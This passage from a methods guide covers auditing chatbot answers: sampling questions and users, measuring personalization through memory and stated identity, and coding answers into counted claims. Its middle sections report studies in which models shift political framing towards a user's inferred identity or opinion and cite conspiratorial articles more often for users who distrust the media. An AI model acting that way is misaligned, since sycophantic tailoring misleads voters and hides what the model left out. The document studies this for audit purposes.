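where N is the number of questions in the frame, y is 1 if the answer contains the claim and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the sampled questions. A question with a chance of 1 in 40 appears in one audit out of 40 on average and counts 40 times when it does, so over many audits every question contributes its proper amount.

Suppose a log holds 40,000 questions about Ellison, and the auditor uses the plan with 100 controversies answers.

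| Stratum | Questions in the log | Sampled | Design weight | Answers with the claim | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 24,000 | 200 | 120 | 40 | 4,800 |
| Policy | 12,000 | 100 | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Controversies | 4,000 | 100 | 40 | 70 | 2,800 |
| Total | 40,000 | 400 | | 120 | 8,800 |

Dividing 8,800 by 40,000 gives 22%, the same as the stratified estimate. The design weights of all 400 sampled answers add up to 40,000, which is a useful check on the calculation.

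The method also works when some questions are more likely to be drawn than others. If an auditor samples 10% of one list and 5% of another, a question that appears on both has a 14.5% chance of being drawn (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), so its weight should be about 7 instead of 10 or 20. If a list contains each distinct question only once, a random draw gives "Who is Mara Ellison?" the same chance as a question that only one person asked. To describe what people ask, the auditor must either weight each answer by the number of people who asked the question or draw questions in proportion to that number and take a plain average.

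Very small selection probabilities can make an estimate unstable. If a question in the log had a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection and the auditor drew it, its answer would count as a quarter of all 40,000 questions, and the estimate would change by 25 percentage points depending on whether that answer mentioned the inquiry. The estimator would still be unbiased over many audits, but that is little help to an auditor who runs only one. Weighting cannot make up for the absence of questions that have no chance of selection.

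### Post-stratification

Sometimes an auditor can sort questions into strata only after drawing them, for instance because the log has no topic labels. In *post-stratification*, the auditor draws a simple random sample, classifies the questions and then applies the known weights. Suppose a random sample contains 230 questions about biography, 120 about policy and 50 about controversies, and the claim appears in 46, 12 and 35 of the answers. The plain average is 93/400, or 23.3%. Weighting the three rates by the known weights of 60%, 30% and 10% gives 22%.

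With 400 answers, post-stratification has almost the same standard error as proportional allocation, about 1.90 points. Post-stratification works badly in small samples. A random sample of 20 questions has a 12% chance of containing none about controversies, in which case the auditor has no rate for that group to weight.

The auditor should classify questions without looking at the answers. Otherwise the auditor may put a biography question among the controversies because its answer dwells on the inquiry, which would lower the biography rate and distort the result. Post-stratification corrects only the mix between strata. If volunteers ask unusually hostile biography questions, giving biography its correct 60% weight won't remove that bias.

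### When the weights are uncertain

So far the weights have been exact, but outside auditors usually have to estimate them. If they estimate them from a random sample of k questions, the variance of the result grows by approximately:

extra variance = Σ W(h) × (p(h) − θ)² / k

where θ is the overall prevalence. The numerator is the 0.0276 that stratification removed, so uncertain weights bring part of that variance back. Suppose the auditor classifies 100 randomly chosen questions to estimate the weights and then collects 400 answers under proportional allocation. The standard error rises from 1.90 to 2.5 points. With unlimited answers it would still be about 1.7 points, because the weights would be no more certain than before.

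Classifying a question usually takes less work than collecting and coding an answer, so it makes sense for the auditor to classify many more questions than they ask the chatbot. DaCoTA's manual suggests this approach, known as double sampling, when the sizes of the strata are unknown. With 1,000 classified questions, the standard error would be 1.97 points.

No such formula applies if the weights are guesses or come from people who don't represent the chatbot's users. The auditor can then recalculate the estimate for several plausible mixes, as in the earlier audit without access to logs. The table adds confidence intervals for the plan with 200, 100 and 100 answers, and biography and policy again stay in their two-to-one ratio.

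| Controversies | Biography | Policy | Estimated prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.3% | 31.7% | 19.3% | 15% to 23% |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 22.0% | 18% to 26% |
| 20% | 53.3% | 26.7% | 27.3% | 24% to 31% |

Each percentage point of weight that moves to controversies raises the estimate by 0.53 points, because the claim rate is 70% there and 16.7% in the other two strata combined. The estimates in the table differ by 8 points, about four times the standard error of each. An auditor with this much doubt about the weights would learn more from better information on what people ask than from another 400 answers. The 70% rate for controversies is the same in every row, which is another reason to publish the rate for each stratum.

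### A test of stratification on stereotypes

BiAxisBias, an audit of stereotypes by Gan and colleagues, is one of the few studies that compare sampling plans on real models. It uses 200 English statements, 20 for each of ten categories such as religion, age and disability. It puts every statement into 401 templates, one neutral and 20 for each of 20 conditions. Each condition changes one feature of a neutral request, such as its tone or the role that the model plays. With eight models, the full set contains 641,600 responses.

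A separate experiment measured the effect of wording alone. The researchers asked whether a model agreed with a statement, using five equivalent questions such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?", all at temperature zero. The yes-or-no answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs. But answers can change even when the wording doesn't, and five attempts give more chances for a change than two or three. The researchers therefore compared three wordings with three identical calls on a subset of 320 pairs. The answer changed in 10.5% of pairs with different wordings, averaged over every choice of three from the five, and in 6.3% with identical calls.

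The difference was 4.25 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 7.5 points when the analysis treated the 320 pairs as independent. However, the pairs came from only eight models and 40 statements, and accounting for clustering by model and by statement widened the interval to between −2.4 and 11.1 points. The result is reasonable evidence about these models and statements but weak evidence about models in general.

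Gan and colleagues compared sampling plans using the 18 conditions in which a model had to choose a definite answer. Their reference score for each model was the share of stereotyped choices across all 360 templates in those conditions, with each condition weighted equally. They then drew audits of 200 responses per model from the existing data, 10,000 times for each plan, and measured how far each audit's score was from the reference.

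| Plan for 200 responses | Mean error | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| Random sample of templates and statements | 1.86 points | 4.8% |
| Stratified by condition | 1.75 points | 5.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from covering many conditions, which random sampling does without strata. The mean error was 6.28 points in audits that used four conditions and 3.80 points in audits that used nine. Stratifying a random sample reduced its error by about 6%, similar to the 8% reduction in the standard error for Ellison under proportional allocation. The stratified samples ranked the models slightly less well than the random ones.

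The stratified plan's design may partly explain this modest result. It used a single template for each condition and put 11 or 12 statements into it, so its 200 responses came from only 18 templates, while the random sample would have used about 150. Responses that share a template form a cluster, and this clustering probably offset some of the gain from stratifying. Drawing a new template for every statement within each condition might have worked better.

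The errors in the table are distances from the benchmark's reference score. That score weights the conditions to ensure coverage, not to reflect real use, and it leaves out the neutral template. A stratified audit could therefore match the reference closely and still give a wrong estimate of how often users receive stereotyped answers.

The scores also count forced choices, which may not reflect a model's view. In another experiment, the model's choice conflicted with its explanation in 34.2% of 7,959 responses. For example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B had to choose "man" or "woman" to complete a sentence about who is better suited to careers in science and technology. It chose "man", then explained that this was a common but inaccurate stereotype.

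## Sampling users to measure personalization

Suppose Ellison's supporters read about the ethics inquiry in 12% of the answers they get, and her opponents in 32%. If the two groups ask equally many questions, the overall prevalence is still 22%, but they read noticeably different accounts of their mayor. An auditor using a single fresh account could not detect this difference, however well they chose the questions. *Personalization* is any change in the answers caused by information the system has or infers about the user, and measuring it requires sampling users as well as questions.

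### How a chatbot learns who is asking

Users often reveal who they are in the prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that in the 2024 election study, statements about ethnicity as well as party swayed the models' answers. Word choice can also be a clue, since someone who writes "illegal immigrants" probably has different politics from someone who writes "undocumented migrants". Users can also describe themselves, or say how they want the chatbot to respond, in *custom instructions*, a text box in the settings whose contents the system applies to every conversation.

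*Memory* also carries information from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT keeps short notes about the user and draws on past chats. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking. About half contained psychological insights about the user.

Even with memory off, the model can often access the user's full name, general location and usage data, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton field audit described below. A name may suggest gender, ethnicity and social class at once, so *Beyond Third-Person Audits* recommends treating the name's effect as a response to the combination.

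Earlier conversations can change an answer even if the model has no accurate idea of who the user is. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) added a request for advice to the end of more than 34,000 real conversations by people who had reported their age, gender and other characteristics. According to the summary in *RealCompanion* (2026), the topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's inferred demographic group did, and models were poor at inferring the group.

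A model may infer who is asking even when the prompt contains no information about the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only the stated identity of the person asking. Scores shifted substantially when the asker was identified as a conservative Republican. Scores obtained with no stated identity may therefore partly reflect an inference about who gives political questionnaires to chatbots.

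### Users as a level of sampling

Each user has a claim rate, which is the share of answers that would mention the inquiry if that person asked about Ellison endlessly. The variance of these rates across users is the *between-user variance*, U. In the example every user is 10 points from the average, so U is 0.1², or 0.01. If n randomly chosen users each ask q questions, drawn separately for each user from the same mix, then:

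variance of the estimate = U/n + (θ(1 − θ) − U)/(nq)

Here θ is the overall prevalence. For Ellison, the second numerator is 0.1716 − 0.01, or 0.1616.

| Users | Questions per user | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 4 | 2.2 points |
| 40 | 10 | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 40 | 3.7 points |
| 1 | 400 | 10.2 points |

The intraclass correlation within users is only 0.06, compared with 0.48 within prompts, so asking each person several questions loses little precision and saves money on recruitment. If recruiting a participant costs $10 and each answer costs 50 cents, the method used earlier for prompts and repeats gives an optimum of √(20 × 0.1616/0.01), or about 18 questions per person, but people may quit before answering that many. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, limited their survey to 13 prompts because participants in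 pilot tests dropped out of longer ones.

The table assumes that each user gets different questions. If every user got the same ten, the between-prompt variance of 0.0816 would be divided only by ten, so the standard error of an estimate for questions in general could not fall below 9 points, however many users took part. Shared questions are better for comparing users or settings, because much of the difference between questions cancels out.

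Chance variation can easily look like personalization. With ten questions per user, the observed claim rates would have a variance of 0.01 + 0.1616/10, or about 0.026. More than 60% of that would come from the draw of questions and answers rather than from lasting differences between users.

### OpenAI's study of users' names

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied fairness towards the person using a chatbot, whereas most earlier research concerned the people a system ranks or describes. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. Another language model then judged whether each pair of responses reinforced a harmful stereotype.

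A single pair of responses is weak evidence, because a chatbot might suggest nursing to Mary and medicine to John by chance, then do the reverse the next time. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. Suppose the chatbot suggests nursing to Mary 60% of the time and to John 50% of the time, and otherwise suggests medicine. The stereotyped pair appears 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and its reverse 20% (0.4 × 0.5). The net rate is 10 points, which equals the difference in how often the chatbot suggests nursing to Mary and to John. It would be zero if the names made no difference.

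Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in less than 0.1% of pairs across random English prompts. The average was low partly because many prompts leave little room for stereotypes. When users asked for a story, the rate exceeded 2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The study found no significant difference in response quality between male and female names or between racial groups. Human raters largely agreed with the judge model about gender stereotypes but agreed less about racial ones.

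Changing only the name keeps the original user's words, so it leaves out other differences between people. Women and men, for example, may write differently and ask about different things. Another limitation is that the study covered OpenAI's own models, and outsiders cannot repeat it on the same private chats.

### Four ways to vary the user

Later studies have varied much more than the name. Their designs trade control against realism.

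| Design | What the auditor controls | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity stated in the prompt | The exact cue, with the question held fixed | What a chatbot would store or infer by itself |
| Invented profile in a real chatbot's memory | The views and facts given to the account | Months of ordinary use |
| Simulated memory in a controlled agent | The memory text, instructions and search results | A commercial product's own memory system |
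| Real people's accounts | The questions and the memory setting | The content of the memories, and people who don't volunteer |

Stating an identity in the prompt is the design that takes the least effort, and it can separate influences that usually occur together. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items. Some prompts described the user as one of nine political types, such as "Committed Conservatives". Others contained a first-person opinion alone, both an identity and an opinion, or neither. Three judge models rated the responses from −10 (left) to 10 (right), and the researchers measured the gap between each model's ratings under right-leaning and left-leaning cues.

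Kimi K2.5 differed by 15.8 points between right-leaning and left-leaning identities, but moved 5.2 points in the opposite direction when users stated an opinion. Llama 3.3 70B differed by only 4.6 points between identities but 10.3 between opinions. Across the 13 models, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.76, so the models that adapted most to identity tended to adapt least to opinions. An auditor who tested only stated opinions would wrongly conclude that Kimi K2.5 doesn't adapt to users' politics.

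When a prompt contained both cues, the average shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the sum of the separate shifts was 6.6 to 10.5 points. An auditor therefore can't add the effects of separate cues to predict the response to a real user, who provides many at once. The identities in this experiment were political types, so the result may not apply to characteristics such as age or occupation.

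In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models user biographies that combined political ideology, race, gender, age and education, and scored each model's position on a five-point scale. Describing the user as liberal instead of conservative moved the average score by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. The other four characteristics had small and inconsistent effects. A separate test used no biographies and changed only politically contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". This reversed the side that the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed ones. Contested terms can also differ in meaning, so some of the change may be a response to the question rather than to the user.

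Results also depend on which cue signals the user's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group produced only moderately similar changes, and that the gap between groups could change direction. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), highly explicit cues led to stronger bias than subtler ones. Few people state their demographic group before asking about their mayor, so an audit that uses such explicit labels may exaggerate what ordinary users experience.

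Putting an invented profile into a commercial chatbot's memory is more realistic but harder. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to store Republican or Democratic views on four issues in the memory of ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT stored nothing when the statements were repeated up to ten times. Longer discussions worked better, although it took eight prompts to store a view on abortion for the Democratic account, and 11 prompts about gun rights failed to store anything for the Republican one. Answers to eight other questions then tended to match the profile, with more mentions of "economy" and "local" for the Republican and "democracy" and "global" for the Democrat. The study used only three accounts, so it illustrates what can happen but can't show how much answers differ between real users.

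Researchers can avoid the difficulty of planting a memory by simulating one. For *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) built an AI agent that received one sentence of memory, a question about the 2026 midterms, and the same ten search results every time. Six models answered five questions under ten conditions, ten times each, for 3,000 trials. One condition used a placebo memory, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk", which had no detectable effect.

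| Memory | Change compared with no memory | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| User likes a given right-leaning publisher | That publisher among the first three sources 39 points more often | 34 to 44 |
| User is a Republican | Balance of sources 0.125 to the right | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| User is a Democrat | Balance of sources 0.035 to the left | −0.002 to 0.07 |
| User distrusts mainstream media | False or conspiratorial article cited 6.3 points more often | 2.7 to 10.0 |

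The balance runs from −1, when the first three sources all lean left, to 1, when they all lean right. The shift for Republicans amounts to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. The search results never changed, so the shift must come from which ones the model chose. In a commercial chatbot, memory might also change what the system searches for, and the stored memories would be longer and messier than one sentence.

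Real accounts contain their users' accumulated memories. Wang, Ho and Koyejo had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste prompts into their own accounts, and compared the answers with those from repeated API calls to the same models. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API answers but only 35% of users' answers. Simulating users with written profiles generally produced more varied answers than real accounts did, while simulating them with chat histories produced less varied ones, so simulations need checking against real accounts.

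The gap between 93% and 35% can't be attributed to personalization alone, because the apps also have different instructions and tools from the API. Repeated API calls show how much the API's answers vary by chance, but the apps' answers may vary more. Separating the user's effect from the app's requires several answers from the same person's account with personal information switched on, and several with it switched off.

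### Princeton's field audit

The Algorithms+Elections Project sampled users to measure personalization from October 31 to November 3, 2026, just before the midterms. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants reported their politics to the researchers, who did not pass this on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent election questions through each participant's own account. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One advice question came from a Texas voter who was worried mainly about living costs and wanted to know which Senate candidate to choose.

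The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side). They received the four answers together in random order, without labels showing which had used memory. This blinding may be imperfect, because a reference to the user's job reveals that an answer used memory.

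ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so an answer with memory and one without it may differ in slant even if memory has no effect. The two memory-off answers show how large such chance differences are, because they share the same user, question and settings. They supply the *noise floor*, the difference between answers when nothing but chance has changed. Earlier audits of search engines used identical control accounts for the same purpose, as Hagar notes. The estimator is:

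memory effect = average distance between on and off answers − average distance between two off answers

Suppose one user's answers get ratings of −2 and −1 with memory on, and 0 and 1 with it off. The four distances between a memory-on answer and a memory-off answer are 2, 3, 1 and 2, which average 2. The two memory-off answers are 1 apart, so the estimated effect is 2 − 1 = 1 point. An estimate from four answers is very noisy, so the audit averages over many users and questions.

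The average effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. If memory had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Distance doesn't show which way the answers moved, so the researchers also measured movement towards the user's own party, which averaged 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05). If the shift is equally large for Democrats and Republicans, memory moves the two groups' answers about 0.2 standard deviations apart, or less than a fifth of a point.

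The published examples are much more extreme than the average. For a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy, the rating was 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, and the personalized answer recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers recommended a candidate outright. Both came with memory on, which would happen about one time in four even if memory made no difference.

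The change in slant seems to come mainly from what the answers emphasize, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), a short item for the journalism site Nieman Lab, quotes their finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

These results are all preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a repost from November 18, gives the same figures with the same warning. The description of the estimator is also unclear. The summary compares the distance between memory-on and memory-off answers with the distance between two memory-off answers, but a diagram's caption subtracts the distance between answers "in the same setting", which could also include pairs of memory-on answers.

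### When memory changes the spread

The choice of baseline matters if memory makes answers more or less variable. Suppose the claim about Ellison's inquiry appears in 20% of one user's answers with memory off. The distance between two answers is 1 if only one of them mentions the inquiry, and 0 otherwise. Two memory-off answers will then differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

| Claim rate with memory on | On and off answers differ | Minus the off–off distance | Minus the average of the off–off and on–on distances |
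|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | −6 points | 1 point |
| 20% | 32% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 38% | 6 points | 1 point |

Memory changes the claim rate by ten points in both the top and bottom rows, but subtracting only the off–off distance gives opposite results. If memory lowered the rate to 10% for half of the users and raised it to 30% for the other half, the average effect would be zero and the audit would miss the personalization entirely. With p₁ as the claim rate when memory is on and p₀ as the rate when it is off, the estimator equals:

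(p₁ − p₀)² + p₁(1 − p₁) − p₀(1 − p₀)

The squared term measures the change in the claim rate, and the other two are the variances of the answers with memory on and off. Subtracting the average of the two same-setting distances removes the variances and leaves only the squared change.

For slant ratings, the same reasoning holds exactly if the auditor squares the distances. The off–off version would show an effect if memory made answers more variable without changing their average slant, and it could hide a real change if memory made answers more uniform. The second case is realistic because *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalization, found that responses generated with memory were more concentrated than those without.

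Princeton's design includes two memory-on answers to each question, so the researchers can calculate both versions. A change in spread alone does not move an average, so the 0.10 shift towards the user's party is better evidence than the 0.12 that memory changes which side the answers favour. However, this measure would miss changes unrelated to party, for example if memory made answers about Ellison focus on transport for cyclists and on schools for parents.

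Neither measure captures all personalization. The model may receive a user's name and location whether memory is on or off, so their effects largely cancel when the two settings are compared.

### Volunteers and their privacy

People who let researchers send questions through their ChatGPT accounts are probably less worried about privacy than most users and may have told the chatbot more about themselves. Suppose memory shifts the slant by 0.15 standard deviations for heavy users and 0.05 for light users. If heavy users make up 60% of the volunteers but only 25% of all users who ask about the election, the average shift will be 0.11 in the sample but 0.075 among everyone who asks. The Princeton researchers asked participants how they used ChatGPT, so they could weight the results by usage if they knew the mix among all users. Like post-stratification, this would correct only the mix of heavy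 and light users.

The auditor must also protect any personal information that the answers reveal. Dash found that 28% of the memory entries contained personal data as defined by the European Union's privacy law. Columbia Journalism Review points out that the system creates a high share of memories by itself, even though OpenAI's documentation uses the phrase "You're in control" five times. Many participants may therefore not know what their accounts contain until an answer mentions it.

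In the Princeton audit, participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and software removed other sensitive information. These protections are reasonable, but people are most likely to hide the passages that memory has made personal, which could make the measured effect too small. To check for this, auditors can report how much text participants hid from answers with and without memory.

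Eloundou and colleagues instead protected privacy by showing human raters only public conversations and having a language model analyse the private ones, producing overall statistics and short descriptions. This gave them a much broader sample than volunteers could provide, but only a company with access to the logs can use this method.

### Is personalization a fault or a service?

Adapting to the user often makes an answer more useful. A parent who asks what Ellison has done may want to read about schools, and a shop owner about business taxes. Eloundou and colleagues note that even adapting to demographic groups can be defended if it makes the average answer more helpful, but that a name does not reliably reveal a person's demographic group. Fu and colleagues make a similar point about politics. A model may be right about what most members of a group believe, but it ignores the individual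 if it assumes that every member believes the same thing.

The case against personalization is stronger when people are learning about a public official. Two voters may receive different accounts of the same mayor without knowing it, and neither can see what the chatbot left out. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, answers presented one side as the only defensible one 18% of the time without any cue, 30% when the model knew the user's identity, and 38% when the user had stated an opinion. Because this obvious sign of bias was less common with identity than with a stated opinion, slant caused by identity could be harder to notice.

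But answers without personalization aren't necessarily neutral. All six models Hagar tested favoured left-leaning sources when they had no memory of the user, so a small shift to the right for Republicans brought most of them closer to balance. In one of Princeton's examples, memory moved an Ohio Republican's answer from −1.5 to 0. An audit should therefore report how the answers lean with and without personalization, as well as the difference.

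Other changes are harder to defend. When the memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article with a false or conspiratorial claim in 54% of answers, up from 24% with no memory. Few users would benefit from being sent to such articles more often, even though a citation is not necessarily an endorsement.

There is also some evidence that people value memory less than the case for it suggests. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used a chatbot over several sessions. Participants whose chatbot had memory rated its responses as no more appropriate, and the chatbot as no more competent, than the control group did. Ratings may miss benefits such as not having to repeat oneself.

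An auditor can classify changes in the answers instead of treating every change as a fault. *ConMem* (2026) compares answers with and without a given memory and labels the effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. Mentioning the ethics inquiry to someone who has often asked about conflicts of interest would probably count as useful. Assuming that a churchgoer opposes Ellison would be risky, because it overgeneralizes from one fact. These labels mostly concern whether the answer suits the user, so an audit of political information must also check whether supporters and opponents both receive the facts that any voter would need, such as how the inquiry ended.

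## Turning answers into counted claims

Every calculation so far has assumed that the auditor knows whether an answer mentions the ethics inquiry, but someone has to read the text and decide. An answer can mention "questions about her ethics" without using the word "inquiry", or bring up the inquiry only to deny that it happened. *Coding* means sorting text into categories that the auditor can count. The coder, or *judge*, may be a person or a model.

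### Splitting answers into claims

Suppose the chatbot gives this invented answer to "Who is Mara Ellison?":

> Mara Ellison is the mayor, now in her second term. She opened the central library and extended the tram line. According to some reports, the ethics board looked into her dealings with a contractor. The board took no action. I can't say whether she is a good mayor.

Researchers usually split such text into *atomic claims*. *VeriFact* (2025), a system for checking medical text, defines an atomic claim as a single, indivisible assertion with a subject, a predicate and an object.

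| Statement in the answer | Counted as | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Ellison is the mayor | Holds office | Stated, neutral |
| She is in her second term | Second term | Stated, neutral |
| She opened the central library | Opened a library | Stated, favourable |
| She extended the tram line | Extended the tram | Stated, favourable |
| Some reports say the ethics board looked into her dealings | Ethics inquiry | Hedged, unfavourable |
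| The board took no action | Outcome of the inquiry | Stated, favourable |
| The chatbot can't say whether she is a good mayor | No claim about her | Partial refusal |

The library and the tram are in the same sentence, so a coarser rule would count them as one claim. *MedSNIP* (2026), a test of medical fact-checking, uses both kinds of rule. In its consumer questions, a sentence listing three side effects counts as three claims, while in its clinical cases each sentence is one claim by default. For Ellison, the choice of rule doesn't affect the prevalence of the inquiry, because the answer mentions it either way. But counting each sentence as one claim would raise the inquiry's share of claims from one in six to one in four.

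*MedSNIP* also instructs the splitting model not to correct claims that look wrong. An audit of portrayal needs the same rule, because correcting a false claim would remove an error the auditor wants to count.

Models can split text into claims reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers and found one factual error and three omissions. The results still depend on the instructions. For *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues compared three sets of instructions before extracting 70 million claims from 1.7 million answers. According to a model judge, one set missed 0.06 claims per three-sentence passage, while the other two missed about 0.25 but produced slightly better claims. The researchers chose one of the less complete sets because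 they cared more about the quality of each claim. An auditor who counts mentions of the inquiry should prefer the most complete set, since every missed mention lowers the measured prevalence.

An auditor who cares about only one known claim doesn't need to split the answers. The judge can read each whole answer and record whether it contains the claim. Splitting is useful for finding out which claims a model makes.

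### Deciding which claims are the same

Once the answers are split into statements, the auditor has to merge the paraphrases. Under the rule in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), two statements match if they make the same assertion about the same entities with the same polarity, whatever the wording, so a claim and its negation stay separate.

Wright and colleagues used a stricter test, *mutual entailment*, in which each statement must imply the other. "The board investigated Ellison over a contractor" implies "The board investigated Ellison", but the reverse isn't true. The test would put the two in separate groups, though an auditor would probably want to count both as claims that the board investigated Ellison. A strict rule can split one claim across several groups in this way. A model judge checked claims that the procedure had left out of a group and marked about 14% as belonging in it.

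Loose rules have the opposite problem. The procedure added a claim to a group if it matched any one member, so two claims that didn't match each other could be grouped because both matched a third. The researchers needed another step to break up large groups. Models also disagree about the harder cases. *MultiClaimNet* (2025), a collection of fact-checked claims, used three models to judge whether claims from different groups matched, and their agreement fell to between 41% and 69%. It merged groups only when all three models agreed, because a looser rule had produced wrong merges.

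People can set the threshold instead. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) describes a method that used 197 human judgements of whether two claims were equivalent, followed by manual corrections. The researchers also set aside any group with fewer than five supporting tweets, which cut the number of groups about US elections from 9,332 to 1,022. This filter makes sense in a search for persistent claims, but it could remove a rare false accusation that an auditor is looking for.

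The best way to find out whether a merging rule matters is to recode the same answers at a finer and a coarser level. Suppose the auditor has 2,000 answers about Ellison and 2,000 about another invented mayor.

| Level | What counts as a mention | Ellison | Other mayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer | A formal inquiry by the ethics board | 14% | 9% |
| Original | Any official inquiry into the mayor's ethics | 22% | 19% |
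| Coarser | Any doubt about the mayor's ethics | 31% | 36% |

The chatbot mentions official inquiries more often for Ellison, but it raises doubts about ethics in general more often for the other mayor. A headline that reported the first result as a finding about "ethics" would get the comparison backwards. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports a similar effect in citation, where the length of the passages models cite can change which model looks better.

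The check takes little extra work if the judge codes at the finest level and the auditor then combines the codes. But the auditor can't just add up the percentages, because an answer that contains several fine-grained claims should count only once at the coarser level.

### Writing the codebook

A *codebook* gives each category a definition, a list of what it includes and excludes, and examples. The entry for Ellison's inquiry might include any statement that an official body examined her ethics, whether or not it found fault, and exclude lawsuits, routine audits of the city's accounts and criticism from opponents.

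Written rules often leave out things that the original coders knew. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, discuss a codebook for statements about European summits. After several rounds of training, its coders reached agreement of 0.78 out of 1, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A model judge also works from the written codebook, so it may fail for the same reason.

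Tai and Li propose a way to find such gaps. When a model's codes often differ from the human ones in a particular way, a researcher rereads five to ten of the cases and looks for the cause. The model may have broken a clear rule, the human code may be wrong, the rule may be unclear, or the case may need a new decision about what the category means. The researcher rewrites the rule only if it is unclear, then tests the new version on fresh texts. In both codebooks they examined, the rewrites reduced the errors they targeted. Catch-all categories need particular care. In a codebook with 12 types of political violence, the model did worst on "Other".

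A model may fail to follow even a clear codebook. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, 2026) tested four open models on coding political events and scored them by *macro F1*. For each category, an F1 score combines the share of a judge's labels that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores across the categories, with a maximum of 1. Fuller guidance raised the average score from 0.457 to 0.633. But reversing the order of the codebook's entries, with the definitions unchanged, altered 21.2% of the codes in a subset of 312 texts. An auditor can run the same test on any judge by shuffling the entries.

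Publishing the codebook lets other people repeat the coding, but too few studies do it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reconstructed codebooks from published articles because most of the political science studies it replicated had not released theirs.

### Stance, hedges and refusals

A yes-or-no code for the inquiry loses information that readers may care about. Suppose 60 of 400 answers state that the inquiry happened, 28 hedge ("according to some reports"), 4 deny it, 12 are refusals to discuss Ellison and 296 don't mention it. The prevalence is 22% if hedged mentions count and 15% if they don't. Leaving the refusals out of the denominator raises the 22% to 22.7%. Readers can calculate any of these figures if the auditor reports the five categories separately.

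Stance needs similar categories. In IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues used a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", plus a separate category for refusals. "Mostly pro" and "mostly con" were for texts that take one side but briefly mention the other. Two researchers labelled 500 answers and disagreed on 14. About 24% of the answers fell into the two "mostly" categories and 12% were refusals, so a scale with only for, neutral and against would have misdescribed more than a third of the texts.

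Llama-3.1 70B, which coded the full set, had a macro F1 of 0.77 on these labels. Most of its errors were confusions between "only" and "mostly", and combining those categories raised the score to 0.88. It almost never mistook a text in favour for one against. IssueBench therefore measures which side a model takes more reliably than how much it hedges. Both scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 500 answers to choose the best of 13 models and eight sets of instructions.

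### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of answers containing the claim in which the judge finds it. Its *specificity* is the share of answers without the claim that it correctly codes as not containing it. The share of answers that the judge flags is:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the judge for Ellison's inquiry has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. With a true prevalence of 22%, it finds the claim in 0.22 × 0.9 + 0.78 × 0.05, or 23.7% of answers. Solving the equation for the true prevalence gives:

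true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.237 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 0.22, which recovers the 22%. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges.

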